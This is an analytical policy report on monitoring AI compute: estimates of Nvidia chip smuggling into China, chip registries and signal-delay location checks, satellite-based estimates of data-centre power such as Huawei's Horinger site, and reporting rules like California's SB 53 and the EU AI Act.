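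Even a chip's location can be ambiguous. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to allow them into mainland China. Trade statistics treat Hong Kong separately from the mainland. Including this stockpile adds about 600,000 H100-equivalents to China's total, more than Huawei's estimated output for 2025, although none of the chips was in use.

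### Malaysia's exports and China's imports

One way to look for smuggling is to compare two countries' records of the same trade. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

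A smuggler may declare the goods at only one end of the route because the law is different at each end. Selling chips that the United States has restricted isn't illegal in China, so an importer there has little reason to deceive Chinese customs. An exporter in Malaysia has more to fear, because American rules already covered the chips and Malaysia has added its own. Since July 2025 it has required a permit and 30 days' notice before anyone exports American AI chips, as Bloomberg's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025) reports.

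A gap between two countries' records can also have innocent causes:

- Importing countries usually record where goods were made, and exporting countries where they are going next. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, who sells it on to Shenzhen, China records an import from Malaysia and Malaysia records an export to Singapore.
- Goods that only pass through a free trade zone may never enter Malaysia's export statistics.
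- The two customs services may use different product codes, for instance if one treats a shipment as servers and the other as computer parts.
- Import values normally include freight and insurance, and export values normally don't.
- A consignment that leaves in late December arrives in the next year's figures.

Freight and timing could explain only a small part of a sixfold difference. Sales through third countries, free zones and different customs codes could explain much more, and an office could test for them. If the servers were sold through Singapore, Malaysia's server exports to Singapore should have risen by a similar amount. If the two countries recorded the servers under different codes, Malaysia's exports of computer parts to China should be unusually high. A gap that appeared only after the United States tightened its rules would suggest smuggling.

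Smugglers can use the same quirks. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport. The servers were worth 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million) and were bound for another Asian country, according to The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports that the paperwork described them as computer parts. If the servers had left as planned, Malaysia's server export figures would probably not have included them.

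If the entire $3.2 billion gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would amount to roughly 180,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents, based on the ratio of value to computing power in the two largest alleged smuggling cases. Smuggling through Malaysia could exceed this amount, because a server that crosses the Chinese border labelled as something else creates no gap.

Researchers find far less when they search individual shipping records for chips by name. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, hardly more than the single consignment at Kuala Lumpur airport. C4ADS believes the true figure is almost certainly higher, because it counted only chips explicitly named in the documents.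 Such records are useful for identifying companies to investigate but are a poor basis for estimating the total.

### How many chips have smugglers brought into China?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents diverted to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimates the total once from the export side, where chips leave legitimate supply chains, and again from the Chinese market, where dealers sell them.

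On the export side, Epoch AI listed twelve cases from indictments and press investigations, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of the cases make up almost 90% of the computing power. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. In the other, press reports say that Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

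Neither number can be added directly to the total. The Supermicro indictment explicitly states only that $510 million of servers reached China, though other passages suggest at least half of the $2.5 billion did. Epoch AI allows for anything between half and all of the $2.5 billion. For Megaspeed, it allows for the possibility that no chips were diverted. It also assumes that reports in general are about 80% accurate.

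The arithmetic is simple enough to approximate by hand. Counting three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the rest gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents, and the 80% for accuracy reduces that to roughly 150,000. Dividing by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have detected then gives the total:

| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled, in H100-equivalents |
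|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full model gives 530,000 for this side, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. Moving the detection rate from one end of its range to the other changes the estimate eightfold. Doing the same with the accuracy of reports, which Epoch AI puts between 61% and 94%, changes it by only about half.

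Epoch AI's main text gives a detection rate of 10–80% with a median of 25%, but a footnote gives 10–60% with a median of 24.5%. The difference hardly affects the central and upper estimates of smuggling, but the lower estimate would be about a quarter smaller with a detection rate of 80% than with one of 60%.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI based its 25% figure partly on research into tax evasion (about 25% detected) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that detection should be higher than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace the earlier sales. This is reasonable, but the figure still relies on an analogy, and using a different crime would have changed the estimated number of smuggled chips.

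The estimate from the Chinese market multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. A few very large dealers can push the total well above this. Epoch AI then adds chips that buyers import without a dealer, assuming that dealers handle about 82% of the trade. Over both years, this method gives 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

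The combined interval is narrower than either estimate's own, partly because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two, so a high draw from one often offsets a low draw from the other. The narrowing would reflect a real gain in knowledge if the two estimates' errors were independent, but both rely on investigative journalism and some of the same chips probably appear in both. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

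Other researchers have reached similar numbers, but the estimates are not fully independent. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's figure for the same year is 169,000 chips. An analyst at the publication ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. The ChinaTalk analyst started with the CNAS estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI took its range for dealers and their sales from the same paper. ChinaTalk's total differs from Epoch AI's largely because Epoch AI assumed that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell generation.

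Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, whose stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They describe the data as patchy and probably unreliable, and dealers can easily advertise stock they don't have. Such estimates can also change quickly. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist thought there was an even chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024, but their later median estimate for that year was eleven times as high.

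The range matters far more for China than for the world. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production at the end of 2025, out of about 22 million worldwide. Adding the smuggled chips gives:

| Smuggled H100-equivalents | China's total | China's share of the world | Smuggled share of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 7% | 19% |
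| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 8% | 35% |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 13% | 57% |

Chip smuggling has little bearing on whether most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. But an estimate of how large a training run China could support might be wrong by a factor of nearly two if it ignores smuggling.

### Registering chips

Estimates like these are necessary partly because the count stops once a chip is delivered. A chip registry would continue the count by recording the current owner and location of each chip under its serial number. Grunewald and Fist argue that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, could set up something similar under its existing powers. Companies would have to notify BIS whenever they exported a controlled AI chip, re-exported it or transferred it to a new owner. If a chip turned up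 in China, investigators could look up the last registered holder.

A registry contains only what owners report, so somebody has to compare it with the chips themselves. For large losses this takes very little work. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were missing, an inspector who picked ten serial numbers at random and asked to see those chips would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one gone:

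1 − (86,000 ÷ 136,000)¹⁰ ≈ 0.99

If only 1% of the chips were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance of noticing that any were gone. This works only if the inspector can get in and the owner can't bring in chips from another site for the day. Megaspeed blocked some attempts to inspect shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

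### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A chip can also report where it is. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends locating a chip by measuring how long it takes to reply to a message. Satellite positioning is a poor choice because an owner can feed the receiver a false signal and data centres are indoors.

A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, which proves that the reply comes from that chip, and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, and the message has to go both ways:

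maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

A reply after 5 milliseconds therefore means that the chip is at most 500 km away. It may be much closer, because cables don't run straight, and the network equipment and the chip take time to respond. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem nearer only by using a link faster than fibre. A radio link could do this, since radio waves travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond. A cautious office would use the higher speed, which raises the limit to 750 km.

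This is easily precise enough for Malaysia. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a Singaporean server over fibre in less than 26 milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds would rule out Shenzhen even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. The method works less well near the Chinese border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, and a few milliseconds of ordinary network delay would leave it unclear which side of the border the chip was on. Hong Kong and Shenzhen are next to each other, and no realistic test of this kind could tell which of the two a chip was in.

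The most serious weakness is that a chip has to be switched on and connected to reply. The H200s stored in Hong Kong would not reply, and neither would chips that had broken down or that a bank kept offline for security. A missing reply therefore has many possible causes, although a reply is good evidence of where a chip is. A registry helps because the office would at least know which chips should be replying and who had them last. An attacker who extracted the secret key could also put it in another device near the server, although this would take considerable skill for each chip.

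Jacob Feldgoise and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared signal delay with inspections and other ways of tracking chips. Feldgoise discussed the results with Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The team assessed physical, postal and video inspections, inventory software and several ways of locating chips electronically, and found that only physical inspections and signal delay were accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable enough. It then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay. Feldgoise also said that signal delay has serious limitations and that inspectors would still be useful, particularly for following up suspicious results.

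Critics writing for Tech Policy Press object that tracking isn't feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little on its own. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The simulations reasonably answer the objection about scale, at least on cost, but the critics are right about location. Measuring signal delay would have confirmed that the Johor chips were in Malaysia, but it would not have revealed that Alibaba was using them.

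### Chips already sold, and the Chip Security Act

IAPS found that a software update could probably add delay-based location checks to chips fairly cheaply, without new hardware. In principle, the checks could cover chips already in data centres if their owners install the update. Someone who has smuggled a chip into China has a strong reason not to install it, so the method will do little to locate the chips behind Epoch AI's figure of 660,000.

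Older chips quickly become less important, though. At recent growth rates, a feature included in every new chip would, within a year, be in the chips that supply most of the world's AI computing power. This gives a monitoring office a stronger reason to start early than the hope of finding old chips does.

Nvidia already has such software. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), submitted to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive said that the company had "developed and deployed" a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone. Because the seller runs the software and receives the information, a government office would still need Nvidia to share it or a legal power to demand it.

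The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location checks a legal requirement in the United States. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require controlled AI chips to have security mechanisms before export, which could include periodic location checks, and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It was still a proposal at the end of October 2026, and Congress was considering further chip controls when Huang testified. Because the bill covers exports, it would not help an office count chips that stay in the United States, where most of them are.

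### Enforcement staff and Huang's testimony

BIS also needs staff to follow up the leads. Grunewald and Fist reported in June 2025 that it had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia and, as of May 2024, reportedly two in-house Mandarin speakers. If all six officers had worked only on Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects, each would have had about twenty. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments also reportedly restrict what BIS can investigate inside China. BIS's whole budget was $191 million, and the White House had asked Congress to raise it to $313 million. By comparison, the servers in the Supermicro case alone were worth $2.5 billion.

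American authorities have tried to make up for this by focusing on suspicious shipments. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that the authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments at high risk of diversion. Trackers can provide strong evidence against a particular smuggler, but officials can't calculate a national total from them because only shipments already under suspicion carried them.

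Chip companies have more money and better records than BIS, but the law gives them little reason to look closely. An American exporter faces criminal penalties only for a wilful violation. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that the company knew about the violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so. Grunewald and Fist conclude that companies have an incentive to do only the minimum checks and often don't know where their chips end up.

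Huang's testimony in December 2026 was consistent with this. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said that Nvidia had complied with export controls, had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, and was still investigating, as was the Justice Department. Two days earlier, he had spent more than eleven hours answering questions from House lawmakers in private. According to the committees' count in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026), his answers included "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times.

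His admission confirms that smuggling happens, which few analysts doubted, but it doesn't narrow Epoch AI's range. The hearing left questions open, including how many chips had been diverted, according to McGuire (2026) in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The missing Megaspeed chips make up almost two-fifths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged cases, so a firm answer about that company alone would improve the estimate.

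## Finding large data centres and estimating what they could train

Customs counts can show how many chips entered a country, but not whether they are together on one site, where a developer could use them for a single training run, or scattered across hundreds of server rooms. Large data centres are hard to hide, though. Anyone can buy satellite images of them and make a fair estimate of the computing power inside from the cooling equipment around the building.

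### From a news report to a power estimate

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group built its public database of AI data centres. The search for a site usually starts with a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. For example, after the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, the analysts scanned images of Madison County for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

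From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* identifies data centres by three features that warehouses lack: rows of cooling units with fans on top, a line of diesel generators for backup power, and an electrical substation. A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs. To count the fans on a cooling unit, an analyst needs commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. Commercial imagery costs from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

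Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment has to be large enough to remove it. Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. The power capacity of the whole facility is about 1.2 times its IT power for a hyperscaler, or about 1.4 times for other operators.

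At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Permits can also help in estimating a site's power demand. Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often size their backup power to match the site's peak demand, although the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup. Grid operators also sometimes announce large new connections. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates from different kinds of evidence, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

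Epoch AI says that a cooling unit's true capacity could in theory be double or half what its model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the unit. In practice, Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. When it could compare the model's predictions with other figures, the predictions were between 77% and 118% of those figures. But Epoch AI had used the same comparisons to adjust the model, which makes them a weaker test of its accuracy.

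Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI first applied its cooling tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Epoch AI used this method in November 2026 to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei built at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) concludes that the Horinger site has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

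The Horinger campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the north zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye assumed they held no powerful AI chips and left them out. Four buildings in the other two zones looked complete and had dense cooling equipment.

The images also showed signs of activity, including what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" around some of the fans. The ghosts appear because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan is in a different position in each. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated log of the observations, also records a crane above one building in March 2026 and cars parked outside it in May. By 18 August, three of the four buildings appeared to be running. The log's estimated start date for the fourth is December, based on a local government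 notice about its completion plus three months for installing servers.

Epoch AI inferred everything else. Using the cooling model, it estimated that the four buildings have a capacity of 286 MW. It then multiplied each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the whole Horinger development area, which reduced the total to about 216 MW. The three working buildings account for 170 MW of that. No image shows how many of Huawei's own racks are in use. If all of them were, the final estimate would be about a third higher.

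Cottier and Bye inferred which chips the buildings contained from what Huawei was selling about four months before each one opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. They checked this against Huawei's total sales. The company had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have taken about 11% of them. That share is plausible for a flagship site, but half or double that share would be plausible too.

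The 90% interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even if the 1.1 million that Epoch AI then attributed to Colossus 2 were exactly right, Horinger could have between 3% and 13% of the American site's capacity. The comparison also dates quickly. On 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which lowered Horinger's percentage to 5.5% although the estimate for Horinger hadn't changed. None of these uncertainties affects the main conclusion about the two sites, because the gap between them is so large.

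How far the result applies to China as a whole depends on whether Epoch AI has found the country's largest sites. Cottier and Bye searched the main data centre regions and reviewed several candidates closely. They found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, Huawei's site at Wuhu and VNET's at Ulanqab.

### From power to chips to training time

An estimate of power becomes useful to a monitoring office once it is converted into the size of training run a site could support. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a total high enough to matter for legal compute thresholds, would then take 100,000 H100s:

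10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

Training would take about 290 days with 10,000 chips. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the original Colossus site needed about 300 MW for 200,000 H100s and H200s, or 1.5 kW per chip including cooling. At that rate, 100,000 chips need 150 MW and 10,000 need 15 MW.

Newer chips need less power for the same work. The table applies the same arithmetic to Epoch AI's estimates for three American sites in late November 2026 and to its estimate for Horinger. The Colossus 2 figures do not include the upward revision. The power figures exclude cooling and other overheads, which together typically add 20–50%.

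| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | IT power for 100,000 H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 85 MW | 2.6 days |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 81 MW | 2.8 days |
| Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 127 MW | 3.5 days |
| Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 210 MW | 36 days |

These times assume that a developer uses the whole site for one run. They would roughly halve if the run used the 8-bit format, as Epoch AI believes most frontier runs do, and double if the chips achieved 20% of their top speed instead of 40%.

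For Horinger, the 90% interval gives a training time between 21 and 80 days. The estimate is good enough for an office that wants to know whether the site could support a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, because the answer is the same at either end of the interval. It would be of little use for deciding whether a particular run had gone slightly over a legal limit.

### What satellite images can't show

Satellite images don't show the chips inside a data centre, and the type of chip greatly affects the estimate of its computing power. If Horinger's 170 MW supplied Nvidia chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the site would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. It is fairly safe to assume that Horinger uses Huawei chips, because Huawei makes its own and can be expected to use them. Assuming a chip type would be riskier for a Chinese cloud company that might have bought Nvidia chips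 legally, smuggled them in or done neither. For most sites, Epoch AI infers the chip type from the owner's purchases in the previous quarter.

Images also reveal little about how hard the chips are working. Moving fans show that a building is producing heat, but a site's average power use is typically only 60–80% of its capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. The fans look the same whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Images also can't show who the customers are. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Reflection as users of Colossus 2, but it had to learn this from other sources, and it notes that such rental arrangements are often secret.

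Some data centres have little visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

The method also works poorly for small sites. Epoch AI warns that data centres under 100 MW are easier to miss and could together hold a significant amount of compute. Based on the figures for Abilene, 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, need 81 MW of IT power, or about 100–120 MW with cooling and other overheads. A site that size is already close to the point where the search becomes unreliable. Pilz and colleagues found that AI supercomputers' computing power per watt grew 1.34-fold a year. If that continues, the same run will need less than half as much power in three years.

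A developer can also split a training run between several sites. Pilz and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained large models on chips at more than one campus. With good enough connections between them, ten sites with 10,000 chips each could do nearly as much work as one site with 100,000. An analyst who looked at each site separately would expect the run to take 290 days.

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because analysts could hardly determine the type of chips, their number or their power consumption from them. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the images don't show the chips, but defends them as an independent check on construction and a basis for broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's later work mostly supports the Federation on power, but Heim and Pilz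 are still right about chip types.

### How much of the world's compute analysts have found

Before Epoch AI began using satellite images systematically, the main public source was the survey by Pilz and colleagues. They ran automated searches covering six years of web pages, added existing lists of supercomputers, and checked the results by hand. They compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from more than 20,000 websites. The earlier estimate of China's share used this list of known clusters, which covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity.

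The coverage of the survey by Pilz and colleagues depended on what companies chose to announce. The survey found about 43% of the H100s that Meta was reported to own, but only about 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. It included less than 4% of the chips Google designs for itself. Companies that sell or rent out chips like to publicise large installations, but companies that use their chips internally have little reason to. Pilz and colleagues could match about half of the 25 largest known training runs to a plausible machine, and found official confirmation for only a third of the 25.

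Coverage has since improved a good deal. Epoch AI launched its satellite and permit database in November 2025 (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). On 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30–79%. Even the low end of that interval is above the top of the range for the 2025 survey.

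The interval is wide because nobody knows the world total, so Epoch AI has to estimate it from chip sales. The database focuses on the largest sites, which is sensible for finding frontier training runs. But if it covers 46% of the world's compute, the missing 54% is more than 200 times the compute at Horinger.

### Visibility in different countries

Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, partly because the chips are there and partly because American local governments publish so much. An analyst can often read a site's air quality permit, blueprints and tax agreement online before construction finishes. Permits can also reveal planned buildings before anyone clears the land, which images can't do.

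Chinese sites are harder to study. Substations there are often inside buildings, and owners have reasons to avoid attention from American regulators. Official announcements often omit the number and type of chips, or give a total for a zone containing several data centres. Pilz and colleagues withheld their methods for finding Chinese machines because some Chinese web pages cited in earlier public reports had been censored or replaced with malware. They still estimated that their survey covered 10–20% of Chinese capacity, about the same share as for the United States.

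Regional compute totals are hard to interpret if they don't specify the precision of the operations. Trivium China (2026), citing Chinese state media, reports that Inner Mongolia had 277 exaFLOPS (277 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) of AI compute in May 2026, or about 17% of the national total. That equals about 277,000 H100-equivalents if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, but only about 140,000 if it refers to 8-bit operations. Horinger, with about 41,000 H100-equivalents at the time, would have been 15% of the region's compute under the 16-bit reading and 29% under the 8-bit reading. Trivium China's comparison with the original Colossus site fits the 16-bit reading better.

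Claims about very large Chinese sites need similar care. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relays a report that the developer Z.ai had finished a 1 GW site using only Chinese chips and switched on part of it. If all 1 GW were IT power and the site were full of chips as efficient as Horinger's, it would hold nearly 480,000 H100-equivalents, six times as many as Horinger. This is hard to reconcile with Cottier and Bye's search unless most of the site is still empty. It may well be, since the reported clusters of 10,000 chips each would use only a small part of 1 GW. DeepSeek's planned data centre at Ulanqab, also about 1 GW, is known only from unnamed sources. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* gives late 2027 or early 2028 as the likely start of partial operations. If construction goes ahead, satellite images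 should show its progress long before then.

In the Gulf, analysts have fewer local records and rely more on company announcements. The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images with announcements about two large data centres, one that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and Colossus in Tennessee. It found discrepancies in both cases and concluded that nobody should rely on official timelines, permits or company statements alone. It also warned that Gulf operators may put substations indoors because of the heat, so an analyst trained on American sites could overlook them.

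A single large site stands out in a country with few others. DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor, Malaysia, has 473 MW of IT power and is the fifth-largest AI data centre by power in Epoch AI's database. Foreign analysts may be unable to find permits or grid records for such a site, but the country's own monitoring office can ask the ministry that approved the building and the utility that connected it. A 150 MW site uses as much power as about 125,000 American households, and a small country's grid planners would have to know about it well before it opened. A site with 10,000 H100s needs a tenth of that power and could fit in an existing city building, where satellite analysts and grid planners might not notice it.

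The same office can study data centres abroad if it buys images and has an analyst who can tell a condenser from a cooling tower. Epoch AI's log for Horinger, a site that cost an estimated $6.4 billion, uses seven high-resolution images.

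## Learning who uses the compute and for what

To learn whose models a data centre's chips are training, a monitoring office can ask the developers, ask the companies that rent out the chips, or check directly what the chips are running. All three methods leave gaps, and the gaps are widest for Chinese developers, who use chips in China and rent them abroad.

### How much compute the leading developers use

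Analysts with no legal powers can already make rough estimates of compute use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers all the compute that five American developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
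| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 28% of the roughly 22 million in the world at the time.

The width of each interval depends a good deal on what the company publishes. OpenAI has disclosed that its power capacity roughly tripled in each of two years, from about 0.2 GW in late 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the close of 2025. Outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products, so the top of DeepMind's interval is two and a half times the bottom. A government that could make Google disclose this split would know more about DeepMind's compute than Epoch AI does.

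Even an exact compute total would not show how the chips were used. OpenAI reportedly split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D in 2025. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of its R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. An office that asked only about large training runs would therefore miss most of the compute OpenAI used to develop its models.

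The dataset includes no Chinese developer. Epoch AI's central estimate for all AI compute in China at the end of 2025 is about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, only slightly above its figure for OpenAI alone. The China estimate excludes any compute that Chinese companies rented in other countries.

### What developers have to report

US President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 set an early compute threshold. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry, to make companies report when they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to describe how they protected the model from theft and share the results of their safety tests. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s in the 16-bit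 format, had to report the clusters' location and total power. Analysts now have to estimate much the same information about clusters from their cooling towers.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports that would also have covered training planned for the following six months. President Trump ended the duty to report when he revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

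California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but requires different information. Every developer above the threshold must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers don't have to state in any of these documents how much compute they used or where the chips were.

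*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies can then check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold and imposes a more direct duty. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a general-purpose model, or of learning that it will. It must also record the amount of compute, and the EU's AI Office can ask for the figure. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

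| Rule | Who must report | When | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked in January 2025) | Companies training or planning to train a model above 10²⁶ operations | During planning and training | Only those under American jurisdiction |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | At release; about every three months on internal use; within 15 days of a serious incident | Not exempt, but hard to reach if they do no business in California |
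| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it | Covered if they offer the model in the EU |

A site with 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's notification threshold, in about three days. If the two-week notification period began only when a developer crossed the threshold, the notification could arrive after the training run had ended. Normally the period should start earlier, because companies plan runs of this size well in advance and know roughly how much compute they will use.

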